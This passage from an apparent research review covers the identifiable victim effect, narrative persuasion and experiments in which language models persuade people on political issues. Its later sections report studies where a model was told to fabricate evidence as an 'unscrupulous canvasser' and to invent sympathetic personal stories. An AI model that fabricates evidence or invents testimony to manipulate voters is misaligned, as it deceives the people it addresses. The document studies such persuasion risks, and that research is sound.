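The lesson, a short paragraph explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics, halved gifts to Rokia without raising gifts to the statistical victims. Printing the statistics beside Rokia's story reduced gifts almost as much. In another experiment, people who did arithmetic before reading the letter gave Rokia less than people who first described their feelings about words such as "baby." Small and colleagues concluded that sympathy drives gifts to an identified victim and that deliberate thought weakens it.

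Their evidence on sympathy is weaker than their evidence on gifts. In the experiment with 121 people, readers of Rokia's story did not report significantly stronger feelings than readers of the statistics, although feelings and gifts were more closely linked among those who read about Rokia without the lesson.

Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018) note in *The elusive power of the individual victim* that the two letters also differed in several ways, any of which could have raised the gifts. Only Rokia's letter had a picture, told a story and explained how the money would help. It concerned only a child, while the statistical letter covered adults too.

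### How publication bias inflates an average

The main meta-analysis on this subject, Lee and Feeley (2016), combined 41 effects from 13 articles into an average of r = .05 (d = 0.10). In the 121-person experiment, the gap between gifts to Rokia and gifts in response to statistics was more than d = 0.8. If gifts vary as much as they did there, a d of 0.10 is a difference of about 20 cents out of $5, compared with $1.66 in the original experiment.

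Even 20 cents may be too high, because of publication bias. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and researchers often do not submit studies that find none. Suppose that identifying a victim makes no difference, and 40 teams each compare two groups of 30 people, about the size of the groups in the 121-person experiment. The averages will still differ by chance. With groups that small, a difference is statistically significant only if it reaches about half a standard deviation (a d of 0.5), and on average one of the 40 teams will find a difference that large in the victim's favour. If only that team publishes, readers will see its result and not the other 39. Averaging more published studies does not remove the bias if they were all selected in the same way.

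When significant results are more likely to be published, small studies tend to report the biggest effects, because they need a large effect to reach significance and very large studies do not. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, point out that the three studies with the most statistical power in Lee and Feeley's collection found almost no effect. One of them had 12,802 participants and an r of .004.

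Lee and Feeley had plotted the effects against their statistical error and saw no serious sign of bias. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed the same studies by fitting many statistical models and averaging their estimates, with more weight on the models that the data support. Some models assume that statistically non-significant results were less likely to be published, and give extra weight to the ones that were published to compensate. Others use the relationship between a study's precision and its effect to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. Some models allow a nonzero average effect and others fix it at zero.

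This reanalysis found moderate evidence of publication bias and estimated the average effect, corrected for that bias, at r = .002, with a plausible range from 0 to .004. The data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect than if there was one. In the Rokia experiment, an r of .002 would raise the average donation by less than one cent.

Some statisticians distrust this kind of correction. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a blog post about the method in general, argues that the method's default settings can pull an estimate towards zero twice. Models that allow an effect assume from the start that small effects are the most plausible, and the method then averages their estimates with those of models that fix the effect at zero. In the post's example, the estimate of a true effect of 0.20 shrinks to 0.10 and then to 0.05. The post also notes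 that an average of zero can hide real effects in opposite directions.

Shrinkage is a reason not to treat .002 as exact. But it matters most when the data are weak, and one study in this collection, of 12,802 people, found a near-zero effect that needs no correction. The point that effects run in opposite directions is harder to answer. Lee and Feeley's effects varied moderately, averaging r = .10 when the appeal identified a single victim but −.09 when it identified a group.

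### New attempts to find the effect

Maier and colleagues also repeated the Rokia experiment and found no effect. According to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, whether the victim was identified explained at most about 0.3 percent of the variation in their results.

Majumder and colleagues repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with 2,003 Americans online, of whom 1,835 passed checks set in advance. Participants read about one sick child or eight, with or without names, ages and pictures, and imagined how much of a $5 payment they would give. Identifying the children made no difference to the amount, nor did showing only one child, nor did doing both. Participants also felt no more distress or sympathy for a single identified child. The researchers added a condition in which the identified children were Russian, and participants offered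 them less than American children (d = 0.24).

*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports five studies with 7,996 people. Its results carry extra weight because Västfjäll had previously co-written *Compassion Fade*. The researchers first asked people to imagine giving money for Christmas presents for 20 poor kindergarten children. Showing a photograph of one girl did not raise the amounts. Adding her name, Laura, and a few lines about her family raised the average, but the increase could have been due to chance. Asking people to picture the child without a present on Christmas Day increased their distress and sympathy, but not the amounts they gave.

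Their fourth study comes closest to victim testimony. Some participants read a hospital's description of its work on childhood cancer, and others read a letter from the parents of a girl who had died of it. Earlier researchers had found that the letter increased donations, but this time it lowered the average gift from $70.70 to $55.51, even though it caused more distress. The letter may have failed because money could no longer save the girl, whereas the hospital's description explained what the money was for.

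The FORRT atlas records one failed replication of the Rokia paper and one of Kogut and Ritov's *The "identified victim" effect*. It lists none later than 2024, though it may not include every attempt. Some newer papers still treat the effect as settled. *BAIT* (2026), which tests whether language models can spot material in news stories that triggers cognitive biases, defines the effect as a "far stronger emotional response" to one named victim and lists first-person testimony of suffering among its signs. The experiments since 2018 do not support a definition that strong.

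### The case for a smaller effect

Some researchers still defend the effect. Deborah Small, who ran the Rokia experiments, said on the podcast Social Science Bites (2023) that a face tends to raise more money than a statistic. Lee and Feeley's results suggest when that might hold. The average effect was statistically above zero when the appeal showed a photograph, when the victims were children, poor or blameless, and when people gave real money. On this view, the effect is limited to a particular kind of appeal, and tests of other kinds will not find it.

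The statistics behind this argument are weak. The average r was .07 with photographs and .01 without them, but chance could explain that difference. Neither average is corrected for publication bias. Lee and Feeley compared studies on 15 characteristics, and only the number of identified victims made a clearly significant difference. Maier and colleagues also found no effect with Rokia, who is exactly the kind of photographed, poor and blameless child the argument describes. Hart and colleagues used her story too, in an experiment with 1,085 people. They removed the differences between the original letters by using the same wording to describe Rokia or girls across Kenya, and they showed each version with a child's photograph, a map or no image. None of the combinations changed feelings or intended gifts.

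A better objection is that many of the new tests used imaginary money. People may be generous with $5 they do not have, regardless of who is asking. Participants in Majumder and colleagues' experiment offered about $3 on average, and in one condition more than a third offered the full amount, which left little room for a victim's picture to raise donations. Hart and colleagues asked what people would donate from a $50 prize if they won it, which is a different decision from handing over a real dollar bill.

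But imaginary money cannot explain all the failures. Kogut and Ritov also used hypothetical gifts in the experiment that Majumder and colleagues copied, and they found the effect. Hart and colleagues cite Lesner and Rasmussen's study of real fundraising letters, in which letters about an identified victim raised no more than letters with statistics. A large repeat of the Rokia experiment, with cash and envelopes, would be a fairer test of the original claim.

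Famous cases such as Jessica McClure's do not settle the matter either. People remember the victims who attracted large donations and never hear about the named victims whose appeals failed, a problem similar to publication bias. Jessica also had two days of news coverage, which few appeals get.

### What carries over to politics

Few of these researchers asked about political views, but Hart and colleagues did and found no effect on those either. In an experiment with 924 Americans, they described one struggling single mother, five of them, millions of them, or one alongside the millions. Support for bills to help single mothers and willingness to volunteer were about the same in every version. Their experiments could reliably detect only effects of about .11 or larger, so they could have missed one as small as Lee and Feeley's average.

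Earlier studies had even found that a single case can lower support for a policy. Shanto Iyengar found this for welfare in the United States, and Hart found it for climate policy by comparing news stories about one polar bear with stories about many. One explanation is that a story about an individual leads people to look for that individual's mistakes. *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect*, a paper on charitable giving, notes that identifying victims can reduce help when people can blame the victims for their situation.

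Blame is likely to matter more in politics, because a crime victim used in a campaign has organised opponents, unlike a hungry child. Dawtry, Callan and colleagues (2020), in *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos*, pooled 55 results and found that observers disparage even innocent victims more when the account of their suffering has more emotional impact.

Political accounts often identify a culprit as well, which could help a campaign. Small and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people felt more anger towards identified wrongdoers than towards statistical ones, and punished them more. The replications concern help for victims, so they neither confirm nor refute this. The word "victim" may also have an effect. *Victim framing shapes attitudes across diverse contexts* (2026) reports five experiments with fictional news stories in which calling someone a victim shifted readers' attitudes,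 but these did not test whether knowing who the person was made a difference.

Who the victim is may matter more than whether the audience knows her name. Hart and colleagues found much stronger support for helping mothers in the United States than mothers in Kenya, whether they showed one mother or many, and Majumder and colleagues' participants offered Russian children less. Unlike a campaign that uses a real victim's story, one that invents a victim can choose her nationality and history, making her someone from the audience's own country whom nobody could blame.

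Whether a victim's testimony is worth a campaign's money would also depend on the size of the effect. Even if the donation results applied in full to an evenly divided vote, the corrected r of .002 would mean a gain of less than a fifth of a point, compared with four points at an r of .05. Neither figure predicts what a victim's testimony would do, because these experiments compare one appeal with another. A campaign deciding whether to run a victim's account would need to compare it with no message.

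## How a personal story changes political views

Many of the donation experiments added only a name and a photograph to an appeal, but a victim's testimony normally tells a story about what happened to the speaker, how it happened and how it harmed her. Researchers call it narrative persuasion when a story changes people's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. *Charting the Empirical Terrain of Narrative Persuasion* (Sun, Li and Wang, 2025) reviews 17 meta-analyses on the subject published between 1997 and 2023.

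### Why a story might get past objections

People tend to resist when they know someone wants to persuade them. A viewer who hears a candidate call for longer prison sentences may think of the cost, or remember reading that crime has fallen. Psychologists call this counterarguing, and most explanations of narrative persuasion concern how a story reduces it.

The best-known explanation is transportation, which means absorption in a story. The psychologist Richard Gerrig proposed the idea, and Melanie Green and Timothy Brock developed it. A transported viewer pictures the scene, feels what the characters feel and loses track of her surroundings. She may therefore not notice the attempt to persuade her, or may not want to stop and argue with it.

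Identification means taking the position of someone in the story. A viewer who sees a robbery from the shopkeeper's side of the counter may come to trust her and accept a conclusion from her that he would reject from a politician. Researchers also try to use identification deliberately. *When Fiction Confronts Prejudice* (Igartua, Hoeken and colleagues, 2026) examines fictional dialogues that use it to counter rumours about immigrants.

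There is little evidence that stories persuade mainly by absorbing people. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 experiments that compared a story with a message without one, such as a brochure of reasons and evidence. About half of the experiments measured absorption. Stories absorbed people more (a path coefficient of .21), and more absorbed people moved slightly further towards the message (.05). The product of the two, about .01, is the part of the effect that runs through absorption, while .13 remained unexplained. Oschatz and Marker urge caution because the estimate rests on few studies. When people answered again later, the effect through absorption was no longer distinguishable from zero.

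Even the .05 may not be an effect of absorption. Researchers did not control how absorbed people became, and someone who already fears crime may find a robbery story more gripping. *Empowering Stories* reports an experiment that did vary absorption, but it concerned readers' sense of control over their own lives.

### Stories against silence and against statistics

Estimates of how persuasive stories are depend on what the control group receives. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) pooled experiments whose control groups saw no message or an unrelated one. Exposure to a story correlated with beliefs (r = .17), attitudes (.19), intentions (.17) and behaviour (.23) that matched the story. The behaviour figure comes from only five results, with 978 people. These effects are moderate, equivalent to a d of about 0.35 to 0.47, and they varied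 for reasons that Braddock and Dillard could not identify.

A campaign choosing between a victim's story and an advertisement full of figures needs a comparison of stories with statistical evidence. Across 65 direct tests with 13,113 participants, the average r was .016. The plausible range runs from −.014 to .045, which includes no difference. The table converts the results to d and to percentage points, again assuming that the comparison group splits evenly.

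| What the story is compared with | People | Effect (d) | Support, if the comparison group is at 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message, an unrelated one, or people's own earlier views (attitudes only) | 7,132 | 0.39 | About 65 percent |
| A message without a story, measured at once | 2,834 | 0.14 | About 56 percent |
| A message without a story, measured later | 2,459 | 0.16 | About 56 percent |
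| Statistical evidence | 13,113 | 0.03 | About 51 percent |

Stories can therefore persuade people without being better than statistics, because good statistics persuade people too. The percentages are upper limits for politics, because all but two of Oschatz and Marker's experiments were about health, where few people have a partisan reason to reject a message such as advice to get screened for cancer.

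Even if stories and statistics are about equally persuasive on average, each can be more persuasive in some situations. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020), an analysis of 61 papers, found that anecdotes were more influential when people were emotionally engaged, for example because the threat was severe, the issue concerned health or the outcome affected them personally. Statistics were more influential when the threat was mild, the issue was not about health or the outcome affected other people.

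A typical political testimonial has features from both lists. A mother who describes her son's murder is talking about a severe threat, but most viewers will see it as something that happened to somebody else. If Freling and colleagues are right, her story should have more influence in a town that has had several murders than in one that has had none.

In Oschatz and Marker's delayed results, the story's advantage had not shrunk when people answered again between one day and 180 days after a single message, 62 days on average. But that advantage is a gap between two groups, so it could look much the same if both messages had lost most of their influence at the same rate. Oschatz and Marker think that the two kinds of message do fade together. Stories had an advantage in changing attitudes, intentions and, at follow-up, behaviour, but no clear advantage in changing beliefs about what is true,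 either at once or later.

Publication bias is also a concern. Oschatz and Marker plotted the delayed effects against their statistical error and saw no substantial bias, but they warn that there is no settled method for detecting it. A similar plot for the identifiable victim effect had also shown no sign of bias, but a reanalysis later put that effect close to zero.

### Stories about immigration and abortion

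Experiments on contested issues are a better guide than studies of cancer leaflets. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three field experiments in which 230 canvassers talked with people about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. The canvassers and the people they met exchanged stories without judging each other, and prejudice fell and stayed lower. The experiments did not show whether the stories or the sympathetic listening changed people's minds.

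*Listen for a change?* (Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of storytelling and listening separately. Trained canvassers held video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 Americans. The topic was in-state tuition for unauthorised immigrants, meaning the lower university fees that states charge their residents, according to Neuroscience News' *Listening Builds Trust, But Stories Change Minds*. The researchers randomised whether the canvasser told a story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser listened attentively and without judgment. The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, and both changes were still present five weeks later. Good listening made people like the canvasser more and think harder about the conversation, but it did not increase the story's effect.

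This is among the strongest evidence that a personal story can change political opinion, because the researchers assigned the story at random, on a divisive issue, and followed up more than a month later. It also complicates the case for synthetic testimony, because a canvasser told the immigrant's story. If a canvasser can retell someone's experience with lasting effect, a campaign may not need to simulate that person. However, participants talked with a live person for ten minutes, which no advertisement offers.

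The content of the story matters too. In *Interventions that Reduce Exclusionary Attitudes*, Aldama and Zonszein tested which accounts of Venezuelan migrants reduce prejudice in Colombia. They ran three survey experiments there between 2021 and 2023, with 12,277 people, comparing two kinds of story with no story. One kind described only hardship, such as violence on the journey or a shortage of medicine at home. The other described hardship but also showed the migrant working and supporting himself in Colombia.

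The story about work raised support for open immigration by 0.10 standard deviations and warmth towards migrants by 0.15. The hardship story raised warmth by 0.11, but its effect on policy views (0.07) could have been due to chance, as could the gap between the two stories on policy. As text, the hardship story barely changed policy views (0.02), while a filmed version with the same wording moved them by 0.15. Two weeks later, more than half of the filmed version's effect had gone. The effect of the film about work lasted longer, perhaps because the film answered the objection that migrants live on public money.

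A victim's testimony resembles the hardship story. It can make people feel for the speaker without changing their reasons for opposing a bill, and film may strengthen the immediate reaction more than the lasting effect. A script that answers people's objections would probably be more persuasive, but real victims do not always have an experience that answers them, whereas a campaign that creates its own victim can invent one.

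The most prominent recent testimony in American politics has been about abortion. After the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, women who had been refused care at hospitals began telling their stories in campaigns. According to WBHM's *Women sharing personal stories about abortion bans have become a political force*, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, found that 20 percent of major newspapers' abortion stories included a patient's experience a year after the ruling, up from 4 percent in 2018.

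*The Personal is Political* (2025) tested personal accounts by letting some participants choose which message to see and assigning others one at random. This allowed the researchers to measure both who would watch a story and how it affected them. Personal accounts reached a broader audience than the appeals they were compared with, and persuaded people more. Ordinary experiments cannot measure the difference in audience because they make everyone pay attention, whereas voters can skip an advertisement.

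Hunt (2019) showed people a video testimonial about abortion restrictions in Arkansas. Viewers knew more about the restrictions afterwards, but the video did not have the expected effect on their support for them. Viewers also felt more empathy for a woman who had been raped than for one whose pregnancy followed consensual sex, which is consistent with the idea that audiences look for fault in victims.

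### Respect for first-hand experience

A story can also change how people see the person telling it. *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts* (Kubin, Puryear and colleagues, 2021) reports 15 studies of what makes people respect an opponent. In a representative sample, people expected to have more respect for an opponent who relied on facts than for one who relied on experience. But when they encountered specific opponents, they had more respect for those who relied on experience.

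In one study, 153 people in two North Carolina towns discussed guns with someone they took for a passer-by. The stranger was a member of the research team who took the opposite side and had memorised what to say. Some participants heard personal experiences and others heard facts. Independent raters scored recordings of the conversations without knowing which kind each contained. Participants treated strangers who spoke from experience as more rational, respected them more and were more willing to keep talking.

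Other studies varied the experience itself. A gun owner who described an irrelevant experience, a business bankruptcy, earned no more respect than one who gave facts. Experiences of harm worked better than harmless ones, such as taking a firearm safety course. Respect also depended on how close the opponent had been to the harm. It averaged 5.08 when the opponent had suffered personally, 4.66 when a friend or relative had, and 4.21 when the opponent had only read about it. The difference between the first two is about a third of a standard deviation. A family makes the same change, from relative to victim, when it uses a dead son's voice to say what his parents could have said themselves.

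Kubin and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's doubts about their opponents' facts. In moral disagreements, participants doubted these facts more than any other kind of statement they rated. They rated a layperson's experience of immigration as truer than a scientist's own research on it (4.77 against 4.47) and respected the layperson slightly more, although they thought the scientist just as rational. Experience had no advantage when people already agreed with the speaker, or when the disagreement was about a nonmoral topic such as kitchen blenders. Testimony may therefore be most useful for reaching opponents. *Perceived Economic Contributions Increase Positivity toward Undocumented Immigrants* reports a similar result from three American survey experiments, in which anecdotes about hard-working immigrants were most effective among the people most hostile to immigrants.

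Kubin and colleagues deliberately studied respect rather than persuasion, and a senator can respect a grieving father and still vote against his bill. The size of the effect on respect is also uncertain. Their pooled estimate is 1.86 standard deviations, far above the 0.38 and 0.54 they report for two individual studies. I would trust the smaller figures, which match the ratings. In the 137 CNN and Fox News interviews they analysed, guests who shared experiences did not get significantly more respect overall.

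People tend to believe a stranger's account of suffering, and anyone willing to fake one can exploit that. In Axios' *Personal stories have power in political arguments* (2021), the psychologist Jay Van Bavel and a colleague, Duke, argue that a false personal story "will have more power to create respect than facts", including the facts that would correct it. Kubin and colleagues did not test that directly, since nobody in their studies learned that an experience was false. But the stranger in North Carolina followed a script, and participants responded to the account because they believed it. Invented testimony would benefit from the same belief if nobody detected it.

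### Whether readers discount a story they know is fiction

For stories in general, the evidence suggests that a fiction label weakens their effect slightly or not at all, although it should weaken testimony if testimony works because people think it happened. In *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact*, Hartung, Withers and colleagues (2017) gave 1,742 people a short story, telling some that it came from true events and others that it was fictional. The two groups were equally absorbed and liked the story equally well. These were literary stories about private life, and the researchers did not measure persuasion. Strange and Leung (1999) did, and found a narrative just as persuasive when it was labeled fiction as when it was labeled news.

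The meta-analyses are less clear on whether true stories persuade more than fictional ones. Braddock and Dillard describe their results on fictionality as mixed. In Oschatz and Marker's collection, true stories were more persuasive than messages without a story by d = 0.09 immediately and 0.11 later, and fictional stories by 0.07 and 0.08. The later difference between true and fictional stories was statistically significant, but it is only 0.03, and it comes from comparing four experiments that used true stories with other experiments that used different, fictional stories.

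Fiction can also affect what people do with money. *Narrative influence on support of a public policy* (de Lint, Roßmann and Vostroknutov, 2024) tested two short stories, narrated by a teacher and a gardener, set in an imagined Dutch future troubled by either climate change or dependence on foreign energy. In a game with real money, readers then paid an average of 77 percent of a small sum towards a new nuclear plant, compared with 65 and 67 percent in two control groups that read no story.

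The researchers also asked whether the person in the story seemed manipulative. Among 49 readers of one story, each further point of agreement was associated with giving about seven to nine percent of the sum less. Among 56 readers of the other, there was almost no such link. Identifying with the character or trusting them did not clearly predict contributions for either story. The link with perceived manipulation is only a correlation, and people who dislike nuclear power may both distrust the character and give less. Both stories raised average contributions by about the same amount, so the suspicious readers did not cancel the effect.

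Not all fiction persuades. *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* reports that watching conspiracist television fiction did not change viewers' minds. In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, Appel and Richter (2007) found that fiction's effects on real-world beliefs grew after reading. One possible reason is that people remember what a story contained for longer than they remember where it came from.

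These results suggest that a charity could label its dramatisation of a forced-marriage victim's story as fictional and keep much of the story's influence. But this inference has a gap, because a victim's testimony, unlike a novel, is meant to be believed as fact, and Kubin and colleagues' results depend on that belief. A fictional survivor can help viewers imagine forced marriage, but her story is not evidence that it happens in their city. None of these experiments compared a political testimonial with an openly fictional version of it.

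In *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion*, Appel and Maleckar presented the same story as fact, as fiction or as a fake, meaning fiction that someone had passed off as true. According to OnFiction (2013), a blog on the psychology of fiction, readers do not treat a fake like fiction, and knowing that an author tried to deceive them can make a story less engaging and less influential. A campaign that admits from the start that its victim is invented may therefore lose less influence than one that a reporter exposes.

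Learning that a story is false does not necessarily undo its effect on readers' beliefs. The Institute for Public Relations describes an experiment by Green and Donahue (2011) in which people read a story presented as fact and later learned it was false. The changes in their beliefs persisted. The researchers' explanation is that people automatically accept what they read and have to make an effort to reject it, so readers may be unable to correct their beliefs even if they want to. Among about 30 readers who learned that the author had deceived them on purpose, those who had been more absorbed in the story agreed more strongly with one of its claims about drugs (r = .58), but absorption did not predict most of the other beliefs.

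Research by Hamby and colleagues, summarised by the psychologist Rhi Willmot, offers another reason why false details survive. People prefer a complete account of an event to an accurate one that leaves out the cause, and a correction works better when it supplies a different cause. Reporters could supply one for the Kuwaiti incubator story, because premature babies had died after nurses and doctors fled. When a campaign invents both the victim and the event, a fact-checker has no true cause to offer instead.

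## What happens when AI tells the story

A language model can write a political argument and deliver it in one-on-one chats with voters. Researchers have run several large controlled experiments on how much this changes people's views, and in some of them the model told stories about other people's troubles. The closest these experiments came to victim testimony was a model retelling a stranger's story, so any estimate of how persuasive a model would be when speaking as the victim has to start from results like these.

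### Eight ways to persuade

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, with 76,977 participants, some of whom took part more than once. The researchers paid adults in the United Kingdom to discuss a political issue online with one of 19 language models. Each person first rated a policy from 0 to 100, such as lifting the country's two-child cap on benefits. The model then argued for a position the researchers had chosen, while a control group had a conversation or read a message about something unrelated, such as pets or phones. Afterwards everyone rated the policy again.

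An effect of 8 points in these experiments means that average support was 8 points higher than in the control group on the 100-point scale, not that 8 more people in every hundred supported the policy.

The researchers gave each model one of eight instructions at random. The basic instruction, which told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, raised support by 8.34 points. The table compares the other seven instructions with the basic one and gives the number of checkable factual claims the models made per conversation in the last of the three experiments.

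| Instruction to the model | Effect compared with the basic instruction (points) | Factual claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Use any mix of the strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Argue like a debater | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Show that other people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Tell personal stories | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
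| Listen first, then argue | −1.53 | 2.4 |
| Basic instruction | 0 | 4.3 |

Storytelling did no better than the basic instruction, which left the method of argument open. The margin of error on the difference is about half a point either way, and the four sets of conversations gave small differences in both directions (−0.64, +0.75, +0.32 and −0.80), any of which could be chance. Models that told stories still raised support by about 8 points.

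The storytelling instruction was to open with a short, sympathetic story about "someone you spoke to recently ONLINE" and to include emotional details. The model had spoken to no such person and had to invent one, so this was close to a request for invented testimony. But participants heard the story second-hand, and the consent form had warned them that they might be talking to an AI, so they had some reason to doubt that the person existed. A campaign that shows its invented victim in a convincing video removes that reason.

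Hackenburg and colleagues similarly caution that people may see AI as less empathic than a human, which would make storytelling and listening less effective when a model does them. The result therefore does not show that stories are weak when people tell them. The average also covers 707 issues, including some with no obvious victim, such as whether to spend money on high-speed rail. Stories might help more on issues with a clear victim, such as sentencing for murder, and a single average would hide the difference.

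The instruction to use facts produced the largest effect, 10.60 points. Across the eight instructions, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The claims also became less accurate as their number grew. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other instructions. A campaign that followed this evidence would fill its messages with factual claims, some of them wrong, and might not use victim testimony at all.

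### A model told to lie

Part of the second experiment tested deliberate fabrication. The researchers told Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, to play an unscrupulous canvasser and make up evidence whenever a falsehood would persuade better than the truth. With this instruction, the model moved people 0.73 points less than it did with the ordinary information instruction, a difference that could be due to chance.

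This result is only weakly reassuring about invented testimony, because the instruction to lie lowered the share of accurate claims by just about 2.5 percentage points, to 73 percent. Both versions of the model made many false claims, so the comparison provides little evidence about what a much larger difference in lying would do.

The fact-checkers looked for checkable claims, such as a statistic about waiting times, but an invented woman's story that her landlord threw her out in January contains almost nothing to check. Since people doubt their opponents' facts more than their experiences, a false story might persuade where a false statistic does not, though nobody has tested this.

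### One message against a conversation

Most political testimony reaches people as an ad, a post or a recorded call, with no chance to reply. Hackenburg and colleagues tested something closer to this by having participants read a single message of about 200 words instead of talking with a model. A message by GPT-4o raised support by 6.1 points, and one by GPT-4.5 raised it by 6.9. Conversations with the same models raised support by 2.9 and 3.6 points more than the messages did.

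These static messages are the best starting point for estimating the effect of a single AI-written testimonial, although the researchers did not ask for stories in them. The readers were also paid to pay attention, unlike people who see an ad during a football match.

A month after people talked with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect remained. That is a lot for a nine-minute conversation, and it resembles the pattern in the previous section, where the influence of one story faded over weeks without disappearing.

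### Are facts really better?

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) dispute the finding about facts. They ran two experiments with 19,145 people on two American policies, a $15 federal minimum wage and in-state college tuition for unauthorised immigrants. Half of the chatbots received the information instruction that Hackenburg and colleagues had used, and the other half were simply asked to persuade.

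The information instruction gave no overall advantage. In the first experiment, it raised support for the tuition policy by 19.6 percentage points, compared with 21.0 for the plain request. On the minimum wage, it raised the share of people who held the chatbot's view by 13.9 points, compared with 13.3. The effect varied widely between models. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 persuaded more people with the information instruction than without it (20.3 points against 17.4), while GPT-5 persuaded far fewer (11.0 against 20.4).

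Chen and colleagues suggest that the choice of models explains much of the disagreement. The choice of issues might also matter. Hackenburg and colleagues spread their participants over hundreds of topics, many of them obscure. A new fact can change someone's mind more easily on an obscure topic than on the minimum wage, which Americans have argued about for decades. Neither team tested this explanation.

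Chen and colleagues had a language model read 4,790 conversations and rate each for the chatbot's use of ten persuasive techniques. Urging the person to do something, such as calling a representative, was associated with the biggest changes of opinion. Arguing with the person was associated with smaller changes, and citing sources and numbers was not associated with any difference. These are only correlations. A chatbot may ask people to act when they already seem to be changing their minds, and argue when they seem stubborn. Storytelling was not among the ten techniques, so the analysis doesn't show whether stories worked.

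The dispute matters less for victim testimony than it might seem, because neither team found that stories persuade people more than facts do. A campaign that chooses a story over information loses about two points if Hackenburg and colleagues are right, but may lose nothing, depending on the model, if Chen and colleagues are.

### AI against campaign advertisements

Chen and colleagues also compared chatbots with real campaign material. In the tuition experiment, some participants watched a video of 30 to 60 seconds in which a person argued for the policy. The video raised support by 13.5 points, compared with an average of 20.3 for the chatbots. The researchers had planned the same comparison for the minimum wage, but a software fault showed participants a blank page instead of the video. They used the result of an earlier experiment instead, adjusted to match the new participants. This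 gave an estimate of 5.9 points for the ad, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots.

The chatbots outperformed the videos by about seven points on both issues, but several differences between the two could explain the gap. The videos lasted under a minute, while the typical conversation ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. Only the chatbot could answer objections. No group watched an ad that AI had written, so the experiment cannot show whether AI writes better ads than people do.

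The best evidence on whether AI models persuade as well as people comes from experiments that gave both the same task. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven such studies with 17,422 participants in total. On average, the models and the humans were equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations that could easily be due to chance. The results varied a lot from study to study, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude Sonnet 3.7, so a newer model might do better.

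Only one of the seven studies was about stories. It compared health stories by GPT-4 with stories by people, in two experiments with 348 and 386 participants, and Hölbling and colleagues count it among the studies in which the model did not outperform human writers. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that a good human writer can already produce a victim story as moving as an AI's, and that a campaign would use AI to produce as many stories as it wants, quickly and cheaply.

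### Getting people to act

A testimonial can succeed without changing anyone's mind if it gets people who already agree to do something. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested this with 14,779 people in the United Kingdom. Participants talked to a chatbot for about seven minutes on average and could then sign a real petition, for example against nuclear weapons or against the ban on work for people seeking asylum. Signing meant entering a name and email address on the petition's website and agreeing to receive updates. A control group talked to a chatbot about a neutral topic such as recycling.

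In the first of two experiments, people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition. In the second, which used new instructions and some different petitions and models, the gain was 19.7 points. The gain in donations was smaller. In the first experiment, those who had talked to the chatbot gave the petition's sponsor about eight pence more from a bonus payment of between 50 pence and £4.

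The second experiment compared eight strategies. A combination of all of them did best (23.7 points), followed by helping people plan when and how they would act (21.2) and leading them through a series of small commitments (20.6). Giving facts about the issue did worst (16.2), although it changed opinions the most. In the first experiment, facts did about as well as other instructions, raising signing by about 12 points compared with 13, so the ranking is less certain than the finding that all the strategies worked.

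One of the eight strategies, "emotional activation," resembles victim testimony. The model was told to stir empathy and moral outrage by using vivid imagery, asking people to take someone else's perspective, and describing an injustice. This raised signing by between 16.2 points, the effect of giving facts about the issue, and 20.6 points, the effect of asking for a series of small commitments. It was not clearly better than the other strategies, so the experiment provides no evidence that victim stories have a special power to make people act. However, the strategy did not require the model to tell a story about a particular person.

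The researchers also found that changes of opinion came mostly from people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the increase in signatures came mostly from people who had. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs testing in later work. It does fit how campaigns have used synthetic testimony so far. The Shotline relied on visitors to its website to send its calls, and most people who seek out a gun control website already support gun control. A victim's voice may give them a reason to act on a view they already hold, and the petition experiments suggest that testimony prompts action mainly among such supporters.

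Signing a petition takes little effort, and Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear whether the effects would carry over to actions that take more. They also think a campaign's main obstacle would be getting people to spend seven minutes with a chatbot without being paid.

### Stories that AI tells about other people, and about you

Some researchers have had AI write accounts of lived experience without asking it to persuade anyone. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), participants read AI-written stories about a public decision. Stories that stressed people's experiences earned more respect and trust than stories that stressed their opinions, but they did not change readers' positions. In experiments on human storytelling, too, an opponent's experience earned respect without necessarily winning agreement. About 39 percent of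 those who read the experience stories suspected that AI had written them, compared with 28 percent of a control group whose text was not AI-written. Some were upset when they learned that AI had written the stories.

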